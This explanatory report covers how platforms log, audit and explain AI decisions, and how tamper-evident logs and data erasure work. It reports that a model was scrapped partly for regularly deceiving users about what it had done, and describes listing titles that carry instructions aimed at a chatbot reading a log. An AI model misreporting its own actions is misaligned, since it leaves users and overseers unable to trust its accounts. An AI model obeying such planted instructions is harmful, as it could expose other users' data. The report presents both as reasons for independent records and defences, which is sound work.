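# Recording, auditing and explaining AI decisions on online platforms

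## The record, the audit and the explanation of a platform's decision

Online platforms use AI systems to make decisions about their users. Classifiers, models that sort items into categories, flag posts and listings for removal. Recommender systems set the order of a feed, and related models choose its adverts. Personal AI agents, the newest of these systems, send messages and buy things on a user's behalf. The people affected by a decision usually see only its result.

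People can check a platform's decision using a record, an audit or an explanation. A record is stored evidence of what happened. An audit is a test of the system, or of its records, by someone outside the company. An explanation is an account of why the system decided as it did. The three are easy to confuse because a company can offer any of them in response to the same complaint.

### One listing, from upload to appeal

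In an invented example, a seller who opened an account on an online marketplace four days ago lists a used camera for €150, when similar cameras sell there for about €600. The marketplace runs every new listing through a fraud classifier, which takes in features (measurable properties of the listing and the account) and returns a score between 0 and 1. This listing scores 0.90. Nearly all of that score comes from two features, the new account and the low price. A rule removes any listing that scores 0.80 or more, so this one is taken down, and the seller asks why.

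| Step | What happens | What someone may later need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Software reads the price, the market price and the age of the account | Whether those values were right |
| Score | The classifier returns 0.90 | Which version of the classifier ran |
| Rule | Software compares 0.90 with the threshold of 0.80 | What the threshold was at that moment |
| Action | The listing comes down | Whether it did, and when |
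| Log entry | Software writes the inputs, score, threshold, action and time to the decision log, the stored series of records with one for each decision | Whether anyone has changed or dropped the entry |
| Notice | The seller receives a message with a reason, as EU law requires | Whether the reason matches what moved the score |
| Appeal | A member of staff looks at the case again | What the reviewer saw, and what they decided |

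The classifier's score is separate from the rule that acts on it. With a threshold of 0.95, the classifier would still have given 0.90, but the camera would have stayed on sale. The seller's complaint might therefore concern the data (perhaps the €600 is for a newer model), the classifier, or the threshold that some manager chose. Real systems also separate scores from rules. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) read the source code that the social network X has released for its feed. It includes a factor that lowers the rank of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The default value is 0.75, but X can override it in the running system, so someone reading the code can learn what the factor does but not what value X actually uses.

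### What companies mean by a trust layer

A trust layer, in the broad sense, is software between an AI system and the people affected by it that records, checks and explains the system's decisions. In the marketplace, it would log the score the classifier produces, along with the input, threshold and action, and supply the material for the notice and the appeal.

Companies use the phrase for narrower and rather different products. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, by Mastercard's chief digital officer (Fourez, 2026), applies it to Verifiable Intent, a specification that Mastercard developed with Google for purchases by AI agents. The specification creates a "tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized" and links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase, so that everyone in a dispute can consult the same evidence. Salesforce's *Meet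 the Agentforce Trust Layer* describes a series of gateways between a language model and a company's staff and customers. The gateways mask personal data (though not, at present, for agents), scan prompts and responses for toxic language, and keep an audit trail of each prompt. Both products keep a record, but Mastercard's is mostly about proving consent and Salesforce's is mostly about protecting data.

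Salesforce also promises that a customer's legal team can use its log to reconstruct "what happened and why". A log of prompts and outputs can show what happened, but it can only partly explain why. In the camera case, an entry with 0.90 and 0.80 in it shows why the rule fired. The seller wants to know why the classifier arrived at 0.90, and the entry does not show that.

### Records: integrity, completeness, hashes and signatures

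A record differs from the documents a company writes about its system in advance. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding applications of language models to account, documentation describes what the developers intended, and the deployed system may since have drifted from that through further training or a changed prompt. A log, which the EU AI Act requires for some systems, shows what occurred. *LAAF* rates ordinary logging as mature, but fuller records as less so. Fuller records give the model version, prompt, configuration and uncertainty behind each output, and no standard format exists for them.

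A log's integrity is easily confused with its completeness. A log has integrity if its records have not changed since the software wrote them, and it is complete if it contains every decision it should. Suppose the marketplace removed 1,000 listings on the day in the camera example, and its log for that day holds 990 entries, all unchanged. The log has integrity but is incomplete, and a seller whose removal is missing has no entry to appeal against.

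Neither property makes an entry true. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026), which concerns data that organisations exchange, treats delivered data as having integrity if they are identical to the original and free from tampering. It gives the example of figures copied accurately from an uncalibrated instrument. The marketplace's equivalent would be an unaltered log entry with a market price of €600 for the wrong camera.

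Engineers test integrity with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short output of fixed length. This output, the hash, serves as a fingerprint of the data. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing the 0.80 in the camera's entry to 0.85 gives a completely different one. NIST, the US standards agency, asks that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a hash picked in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. If the marketplace could find two different entries with the same hash, it could show one to the seller and the other to a regulator, and both would match the hash on file.

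A hash can reveal a change to an entry only to someone who holds an earlier copy of the hash. A marketplace that keeps both the entry and its hash can change the entry and quickly compute a new hash.

A digital signature also ties the data to a signer. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the record's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the record, and the check fails if the record has changed. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature gives assurance of where data came from and that they are unchanged, and makes it hard for the signer to disown them later. A signature does not keep the data secret. If the marketplace signs the camera's entry and sends the seller a copy on the day of the removal, it cannot plausibly claim a month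 later that the threshold was 0.70. However, a valid signature does not show that the entry was correct when it was signed.

Systems for AI agents often lack this kind of evidence. *Right to History* (2026) states that a person who delegates work to an agent needs to know what happened, prove it to third parties, and verify that the agent stayed within its authority. It reviews several existing frameworks and finds permission checks and approval switches, but no lasting record that an outsider could verify. An approval switch can stop an unwanted purchase, but it does not help show afterwards that the user approved a particular purchase.

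### Audits: testing from outside

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of the field, defines an algorithm audit as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behaviour. "Public" here covers commercial systems as well as those in policing or education. The usual method does not require the company's help. In the formal description in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022), the platform runs an algorithm *A*, and the auditor submits a request *x* as any user could and records the answer *A*(*x*). The auditor writes code to repeat this many times, then publishes an analysis of the answers.

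An auditor of the marketplace might upload 400 test listings in 200 pairs. Each pair offers the same item at the same low price, once from a new account and once from an account several years old. If the marketplace removes 150 of the listings from new accounts and 20 of those from old ones, that is strong evidence that account age affects removal. The audit doesn't show whether account age affected the decision about one particular camera.

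The marketplace could run the same test on itself, with better access and at lower cost, but outsiders might not believe the result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reports a growing consensus that conflicts of interest can undermine the assurance internal audits give outsiders. It also calls for external audits to end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on.

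Bekavac and Mayer write that auditors who see only a system's inputs and outputs can show how it behaves but not why. Reading the source code could explain why, but a 2025 review they cite found that only one of 176 auditing studies had inspected it directly. When Bekavac and Mayer read X's code, they could not follow it past 13 points where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

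An auditor with access to the decision log can check whether all 170 removed test listings appear in it.

### Explanations: faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

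Imagine that the marketplace tells the seller that the photographs appear to come from another website. The message is plausible, because frauds often use borrowed photographs, but it is unfaithful, because this classifier takes no photographs as input. The seller takes new pictures, lists the camera again at €150, and loses the listing a second time. A message that cited the new account and the low price would have been faithful, and the seller could have acted on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give a graver example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

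Neither the seller nor a panel of experts could tell the two messages apart by reading them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model worked.

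Explanations can only be tested indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. A common proxy is to remove the factors an explanation cites as important and see whether the decision changes. If the marketplace reruns the camera listing with an account age of three years and the score hardly changes, "your account is new" was a poor explanation.

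Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. A notice that mentions the price but not the age of the account is partly faithful. Whether that is enough depends on what the seller does next. Raising the price to €550 may or may not bring the score below 0.80 if the account stays the same.

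### How one can hold while another fails

Suppose the camera's log entry is intact, but the notice gives the photographs as the reason for the decision. The record is sound but the explanation is false, so a reviewer who opens the entry during the appeal may catch the mismatch. Now suppose the notice correctly names both features, but the software never wrote an entry. The explanation is faithful, but the marketplace can't prove it, because nobody can show what the threshold was that day or that the classifier ran at all.

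An audit can fail even when the record and the explanation are in order. An auditor who tests only with old accounts will see few removals and may pass the marketplace. Even a thorough audit does not protect an individual record, because the results of the 400 test listings would be the same if an employee had later altered the camera's entry.

The decision can be wrong even when the entry is accurate, the audit competent and the notice faithful. An honest seller who is clearing out a relative's house and wants the camera gone by the weekend may still have the listing removed. Any threshold produces some errors of this kind. Whether 0.80 is the right one depends on how the marketplace weighs lost sales against frauds, and better evidence about the decision will not settle that.

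### Ranking, adverts and personal agents

Removal is the easiest kind of decision to contest, because the user can see that it has happened. If the marketplace had moved the camera to the fortieth page of search results instead, the seller might have noticed only that no buyers got in touch. Ranking is also harder to record. Bekavac and Mayer describe how X assembles its main feed. Software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, models predict how the user will engage with each, filters remove those that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last stage mixes in adverts. A post's position depends on the other posts it is ranked against, so a record of its own score would not explain where it appeared.

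Platforms are now adding language models to these systems. X has built its model Grok into moderation and ranking, but the model's prompts and weights are not public. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company is merging language models with its recommendation and advertising systems.

Personal agents also raise the question of what the user authorised. One current example is Dots, OpenAI's assistants inside ChatGPT. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts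 a refund request once the user approves. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises to run a security check on every purchase and to keep the card details from the agent.

If such an agent had bought the €150 camera before the marketplace removed it, the buyer would want to see the instruction, the approval and each step in between. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log an agent's inputs, tool use, outcomes and rejected plans, and to give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes OpenAI's new activity view, which shows background work and lets users monitor, stop or redirect it. Users have no obvious way to tell from the view alone whether it shows all of that work.

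An AI agent's own account of what it did is no substitute for an independent record. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Evidence that an email went out, for example, has to come from the mail server or from other software whose records the model cannot add to or change.

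## What a decision log holds, who can query it and how personal data is erased

A reviewer checking the camera's removal three months later can't rely on the marketplace's live systems, which hold only the current prices, classifier and threshold. The decision log, or files it identifies, must contain everything the reviewer needs from the day of the removal.

### The fields of one entry

A full entry for the camera might look like this.

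| Field | The camera's entry | What nobody could settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 48213; 14 May 2026, 10:42:07 | Whether the removal came before or after a change of rules |
| Input snapshot | Price €150; market price €600; account age 4 days | Whether the classifier had the right facts |
| Model version | Fraud classifier 7.3 | Which classifier to rerun |
| Policy version | Listing policy of 1 April 2026 | Whether the rule was in force that day |
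| Score | 0.90 | How close the case was |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Whether 0.90 was high enough for removal |
| Rule applied | F2: remove at or above the threshold | Why the listing came down instead of going to a member of staff |
| Human approval | None | Whether anyone looked before the removal |
| Action | Remove the listing | What the software tried to do |
| Effect | Listing offline at 10:42:09 | Whether it succeeded |

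The input snapshot has to contain the values themselves. If the entry only pointed to the seller's account and the marketplace's price database, then thirty days later the account would be 34 days old and similar cameras might sell for €520. A reviewer who reran the classifier on those values might get 0.55, and would wrongly conclude that the listing should have stayed up.

If a log entry omits the threshold, a reviewer cannot tell whether a removal followed the rule or resulted from a bug. A removal after a score of 0.90 could be correct under a threshold of 0.80 or a software fault under a threshold of 0.95. If the entry omits the model version, the reviewer might rerun the inputs through version 7.4, get 0.72, and not know whether the classifier had changed or the entry was wrong. A correct version number helps only if the marketplace has kept a working copy of the old classifier.

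A decision log needs separate fields for an action and its effect because an instruction can fail. The software may order a listing removed while a cached copy stays visible for another hour. An AI agent may submit a payment that the bank rejects.

For ranking, the input snapshot is very large. Suppose a platform stored 20 predictions for each of the about 1,700 candidate posts considered for a feed like X's, at 4 bytes per prediction. One refresh of one feed would take 136 kilobytes, and 100 million refreshes a day would take 13.6 terabytes, not counting the posts themselves. A platform can save space by keeping full snapshots of only a random sample of refreshes, but then it will have no snapshot for most users who ask about their own feed.

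### Two draft formats for agent logs

Logs of AI agents need further fields, such as the user's instruction and each call the agent makes to outside software. Individuals have submitted drafts of two proposed formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed either of these. The first versions of both expired in the autumn of 2026.

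*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record with eleven mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. The seven types of action include calling a tool, making a decision and escalating to a person. In the draft's worked example, an agent transfers £500, and its log contains the start of the session, a request to a sanctions-screening service, the service's reply, and a decision to approve the transfer with a confidence of 0.97.

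Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes keeping fewer, more detailed records. SCITT is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements with an independent service. An agent's operator would write one record for every "material action", meaning one that moves money, changes a contract, touches regulated data, materially affects a person's rights or interests, or commits an outside system to something hard to undo. The operator would then sign the record and send it to an evidence custodian, a separate organisation with no stake in the agent's behaviour.

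Neither format fully covers the fields in the camera's entry.

| Field | Sharif | Emirdag |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | Hash only, optional | Hash required, written summary optional |
| Model version | Agent version required, model name optional | One required entry for model and software versions |
| Policy and rule | Optional reference | Required list of references, which may be empty |
| Score | Optional confidence and risk scores | No field |
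| Threshold | No field | No field |
| Human approval | Optional note of a human override | Optional references to the user's intent and authority |
| Action | Seven types, with details | Eight types, and operators can add their own |
| Effect | Five possible outcomes | Five possible outcomes, and a hash of the output |

The formats probably lack a threshold because they are meant for agents. An agent that books a flight seldom compares a score with a fixed number, whereas moderation software mainly makes such comparisons. A marketplace could add a threshold to the details of a decision in Sharif's format, but other companies' software could not interpret it.

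To protect privacy, Sharif stores hashes in the log and forbids raw inputs and outputs, which operators who need them are told to keep in a separate system. A reviewer with only the log would see a 64-character hash instead of the camera's price. If the marketplace provides its saved copy of the inputs, the reviewer can hash it to confirm that it matches the original. If the marketplace has lost the copy, the reviewer can't use the log to tell the seller which price the classifier used.

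One optional field in Emirdag's format would suit personal agents that shop for their users. It holds the user's limits, such as a maximum price, permitted shops or a cap on repeat purchases. If a user had told an agent to spend at most €200 on a camera, the record of the €150 purchase could include that instruction, so that someone reading the record could check whether the agent followed it.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

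The EU's AI Act requires logs only for the systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current rules. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer (the organisation that uses the system).

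Article 12 sets a minimum list of log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention thresholds or model versions, and it doesn't require tamper-evident logs, although Emirdag describes it as concerning "tamper-resistant logging".

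Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires them to keep. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs on a reasoned request. None of these articles gives the person affected by a decision access to the log.

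These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which range from hiring to border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as safety components. The date for Annex III systems had been 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market when the rules start will come under them only if its design then changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

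According to the regulation, one reason for the delay is that technical standards arrived late. Two of the planned standards, both still drafts in 2025, concern logs. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. Without a finished standard, each company has to decide for itself which events are "relevant", so two companies with similar products may keep quite different logs.

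The drafts for agents are no substitute, and their legal references need checking. Sharif cites Article 12 for the six-month minimum, which is in Article 19, and treats August 2026 as the starting date. Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for twelve months, which is stricter than the Act.

#### Platform systems outside the high-risk list

Most of the decisions that platforms make about users fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive. The list does not include removing posts or listings, ranking an ordinary feed, or choosing commercial adverts. The guidelines expressly exclude general recommender systems that happen to recommend political content, even though such systems can influence political opinions. Classification depends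 on the purpose the provider intends. The marketplace's fraud classifier is also outside the rules, since no entry covers it and the credit-scoring entry makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

Annex III classes some platform systems as high-risk, including software that targets job adverts, filters applications, or assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. It also covers credit scoring, which a marketplace might use if it lets buyers pay in instalments. The Commission's draft adds the targeting of political adverts, including by specialised recommender systems, and chatbots that campaigns build to win over voters. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the draft treats human oversight as a duty that applies to systems already in it.

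A harder case is a feed that a platform deliberately adjusts during an election. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a pro-democracy network, recommends that the guidelines cover moderation and recommender systems tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. The draft guidelines mention specialised recommender systems only under political advertising. EPD expects the final version by the end of 2026. The test of intention makes such cases hard to prove from outside, because the evidence that a platform adjusted its ranking for an election would be in the platform's own records. The logging duty applies only once the system counts as high-risk.

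The draft classes AI that helps a dispute-resolution body interpret facts and law as high-risk if the body's outcome has legal effects, for example because it binds the trader. AI used by a body that can only recommend a solution is not classed as high-risk. The bodies that hear disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, cannot impose a binding settlement, so their AI would usually not be high-risk.

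### Getting an answer out of the log

A log that only engineers can read doesn't help the seller, so a program or person has to turn a question such as "Why did you take down my camera?" into a search, find the right entry, and put the result into words.

The simplest method is a fixed lookup. The seller clicks on the listing, and software fetches the latest entry with that listing's number and puts its fields into a prepared sentence: "We removed this listing automatically on 14 May because its fraud score was above our limit." The same entry always produces the same answer, and engineers can test every sentence in advance. But the seller can only get answers to questions the designers expected. If the designers didn't include the input snapshot, the seller can't find out that the classifier used a market price of €600.

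An account-status page runs several fixed lookups whenever the user opens it and lists the restrictions now in force. It helps users find decisions they might not otherwise notice, such as a block on appearing in search results. But if the page covers removals and suspensions and omits demotions, it will misleadingly show no restrictions to a seller whose camera listing has been demoted to the fortieth page of results. A restriction that has ended may also disappear from the page, although the log still has the entry.

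A data-access request is slower but potentially much broader. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. The account age, the score and the removal all relate to the seller, so the request should cover them even if no page displays them. The right covers only the personal data in the log, so the marketplace may argue that it can withhold the 0.80 threshold, which applies to everyone and would show people how to evade the classifier. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but removing one listing for a second-hand camera may not be serious enough to qualify.

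The two agent drafts do little to help users query or access logs. Sharif's draft defines ways to export a whole log, including as a spreadsheet, though the spreadsheet may omit optional fields. Emirdag's draft excludes query tools and access for people whose data is logged from its scope, and lists auditors, regulators, insurers and counterparties as the readers of the evidence.

#### A chatbot that reads the records

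A chatbot can accept questions nobody prepared for. The seller might ask whether a higher price would have kept the camera on sale, or why a friend's similar listing stayed up. A language model turns the question into a search, ordinary software runs it, and the model writes an answer from the entries found.

Each stage can go wrong separately. The model may search for the wrong listing, particularly if the seller has removed and relisted the camera several times. It may find the right entry but confuse the score with the threshold. It may also add a reason that the entry doesn't contain, such as stolen photographs, because that is a common reason for removals. An answer may cite the right entry number next to a claim that the entry doesn't support, and few users will open the entry to check.

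These errors add up. If the search finds the right entry 98% of the time, and the model reports that entry accurately 97% of the time, about 95% of answers will be right. Out of 10,000 questions, nearly 500 would get a wrong answer, even if the log contained no mistakes. A company can measure its own rates by asking the chatbot about entries with known contents, using many different wordings, and comparing each answer with the entry. It should count failed searches separately from misreported entries, because they need different fixes.

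Software can remove some of the risk by copying numbers, dates and reasons from the entry into the answer, so that the model only writes the sentences around them. It can also show the entry itself below the answer. The software, not the model, should limit every search to the records of the logged-in user, because a model with access to the whole log might reveal another seller's data to someone who phrases a request cleverly. Sellers write the text in their listings, and a title could include an instruction aimed at the chatbot, so the chatbot has to treat everything it finds in the log as data rather than instructions.

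The marketplace cannot answer the seller's question about a higher price by searching the log, which contains only one score for one price. It would have to run classifier 7.3 again with the higher price, and a chatbot that answers from the log entry alone is guessing.

### Erasing personal data from a log that must not change

Six months after the removal, the seller closes the account and asks the marketplace to erase all their personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, but a company may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month retention duty might justify keeping a high-risk system's log, although data protection law takes precedence over that duty. The fraud classifier is not high-risk, so the marketplace would need another ground to refuse.

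A tamper-evident log makes erasure difficult by design. Each entry commonly includes the hash of the entry before it. If the marketplace blanks out entry 48213, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 48214. The check for tampering then flags a lawful deletion as tampering.

This problem is most severe with blockchains, which are chained records that many parties hold copies of, because nobody can make every holder delete a copy. On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities work together, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), replacing a version from April 2025. According to the headline of PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the advice is to keep personal data off the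 chain. A company that copies its log entries to a public blockchain has the same reason to keep names and phone numbers out of them.

Platforms usually make personal data erasable by splitting each log entry. The personal details, called the payload, go into an ordinary database, and the log stores only a hash of them. To erase a seller's data, a marketplace deletes the payload. The log doesn't change, so its checks still pass. This works only if nobody can recover the payload from the hash.

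#### Why a plain hash of a phone number hides little

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but anybody can run it forwards on guesses. A ten-digit phone number has 10 possible values for each digit, so there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible numbers. A single modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At one billion a second, the arithmetic is

10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds

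to hash every possible number and find the one that matches the log. Real numbers follow national patterns, so the search is usually shorter. The length of the hash, 256 bits, is no protection, because the attacker is trying out phone numbers and not hashes. Someone with 320 gigabytes of storage could keep all ten billion results in order and look up any further number almost at once. Matching hashes also reveal which entries concern the same person, even before anyone works out who it is.

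Adding a secret random value, called a salt, to data such as a phone number before hashing it prevents an attacker from recovering the data by hashing every possibility. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which would take around 10²² years to try at a billion guesses a second. If the salt is stored in the log next to the hash, an attacker can add it to each of the ten billion possible phone numbers and test them all in ten seconds. Using a different salt for each entry still slows an attacker who knows the salts, because each entry needs its own search. Searching a million entries would take ten million seconds, or about 116 days on one graphics card, whereas a single ten-second search would cover them all without salts.

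The marketplace should therefore create a new random salt for each entry and store it with the payload, outside the log. Once both are deleted, nobody can test guesses about the payload against the hash left in the log. Until then, an auditor who needs to check the entry can ask for the payload and the salt.

Neither draft for agent logs requires salts. Emirdag's format lets an operator redact a field before signing the record, and keeps a "redaction receipt" with the SHA-256 hash of the original value. Records of payments, credit decisions and access to regulated data must contain at least one such receipt. Without a salt, anyone who can read the record can recover a hidden phone number in seconds. The custodian may not delete records once it has admitted them, but the draft leaves erasure to the custodian's own procedures without explaining how erasure is compatible with the ban on deletion.

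In Sharif's procedure, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's number, time and links, gives the reason for the deletion, and stores the original record's hash so that the next link in the chain can still be checked. Sharif says this removes all personal data from the record, but someone who knows most of the original could use the hash to test guesses about the rest. This is easier the more predictable the missing fields were. Because the operator writes the reason for the deletion, a dishonest one could also remove an embarrassing record and cite the GDPR. The chain would still pass its checks, so an auditor would have to ask for the erasure request itself.

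#### Deleting keys, and the epoch key problem

Copies make deletion unreliable. The payload may be in last week's backup, on a second server and in an analyst's spreadsheet. If the marketplace encrypts the payload before storing it anywhere and keeps the key in a separate system, it only has to delete the key. When the seller asks for erasure, the marketplace destroys the key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once. If the log holds a hash of the encrypted payload, an auditor can still confirm that the encrypted data is unaltered. But if the entry also contains a plain hash of the unencrypted phone number, someone could recover the number by hashing possible phone numbers until one matches.

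To erase one entry and keep the others, the marketplace needs a separate key for each event. Storing and protecting millions of keys is a nuisance, so engineers often derive them from one master key per period, known as an epoch key. Let *K* be the epoch key for 14 May. The key for entry *i* is

*kᵢ* = *F*(*K*, *i*)

where *F* is a keyed hash function, which mixes a secret key into the data it hashes. The software needs to store only *K*. Whenever someone has permission to read entry 48213, it computes *F*(*K*, 48213), decrypts the payload, and discards the result.

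If the marketplace answers the seller's request by deleting only the key for entry 48213, the seller's data remains readable. The epoch key *K* still exists and the entry number is in the log, so anyone with access to *K* can compute the same event key again. Salts that software derives from an epoch key have the same weakness.

Deleting *K* works, but it erases too much. If the marketplace removed 1,000 listings that day, fulfilling one seller's request would also make the records of the other 999 unreadable, including those of sellers who are appealing.

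The simplest solution is to give each event its own random key, generated independently of the others. At 32 bytes per key, the keys for the 1,000 removals take up 32 kilobytes, and keys for a billion decisions would take up only 32 gigabytes. Protecting all those keys and making sure their backups expire is harder than storing them. Alternatively, the marketplace can keep the epoch key *K* until the first erasure request, then compute and store the 999 keys it still needs, and destroy both *K* and the key for entry 48213.

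A tree of keys needs less storage. The epoch key generates two keys, each of those generates two more, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 keys at the bottom, one for each event. Each step is one-way, so a key can be used to derive the keys below it but not those above or beside it. To erase one event, the software stores the ten keys that branch off the path from the top of the tree to that event's key, then destroys every key on the path. The ten stored keys can regenerate the other 1,023 event keys (512 + 256 + 128 and so on down to 1), but not the erased event's key.

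All these methods fail if a copy of a destroyed key survives. A backup of *K* from the evening of 14 May would restore every payload from that day, so the marketplace has to know where its key backups are and how long it keeps them. An outsider can't verify that the last copy is gone, and has to rely on the company's procedures or on hardware that never releases its keys.

Some personal data may also remain outside the encrypted payload. Emirdag warns that an agent's identifier, timestamps and sequence numbers reveal when and how often it acts. For a company's payment system, this pattern is mostly a commercial secret. But a personal agent works for one individual, so its identifier points to that person, and the timestamps show when it was shopping or sending email for them. A log that has to support erasure needs to encrypt these fields too, or replace the identifier with a random one and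 let the operator delete the record linking it to the user.

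## How hash chains, Merkle trees and public anchors expose tampering

Suppose a marketplace employee wants it to look as if someone had reviewed the camera's removal after the seller appeals. The employee opens entry 48213 and replaces "None" in the human approval field with a colleague's name. An ordinary database would keep only the new value. Engineers use hashes to make such an edit detectable, starting with a simple chain and adding other structures for cases the chain doesn't cover.

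### The hash chain and its last record

In a hash chain, each log record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone edits entry 48213, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 48214. A program that checks the stored hashes will also detect a record deleted from the middle of the log, or two records that have swapped places.

The check misses a change to the last record because no later record holds its hash. At 1,000 removals a day, each record is the last one for about 86 seconds on average, and an edit during that time leaves no trace. Someone could also delete the last fifty records, which would leave a shorter chain with every link intact.

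An employee can also hide an edit to an older record by recomputing every later hash. Hash functions are public, so the employee can correct the hash stored in entry 48214. This changes that entry's own hash, so the employee then corrects the hash stored in entry 48215, and so on to the end of the log. A laptop could do this for a million records in seconds, and the rebuilt chain would pass the check.

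As with a single entry, only an earlier hash kept out of the employee's reach can expose the change. If a regulator had received the hash of the day's last entry on the evening of 14 May, it could compare that hash with the one for the same entry in the rebuilt chain and see that they differ. The regulator's hash covers the whole log up to that point, because the last entry contains the hash of the one before it, and so on back to the start.

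### What an honest machine can protect

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with a related problem, an intruder who breaks into a machine and wants to rewrite its log. The steps of their method are in an earlier conference paper, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine shares a secret key, *A*₀, with a trusted machine somewhere else. It uses the key to compute a code that authenticates the first link of the hash chain, and stores the code with the record. Then it replaces the key with the key's hash,

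*A*₁ = *H*(*A*₀)

and destroys the old key. It repeats this after every record. The trusted machine can compute all the keys from *A*₀, but an intruder who arrives after record 48213 finds only the next key and can't run the hash backwards. The intruder therefore can't write valid codes for altered older records. Deleting records is still possible, but the trusted machine will notice the gap when the two machines next connect.

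Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control of the machine, since the attacker then decides what it records. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can only add data, such as a write-once disk or a printer, and they mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They add that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one doesn't need their scheme, because it can send each record there as it writes it.

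This limit matters more for a platform than for a hacked server. The marketplace owns the logging machine and may have chosen *A*₀ itself. If it kept a copy, it could recompute every key and rewrite the log from the first record. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

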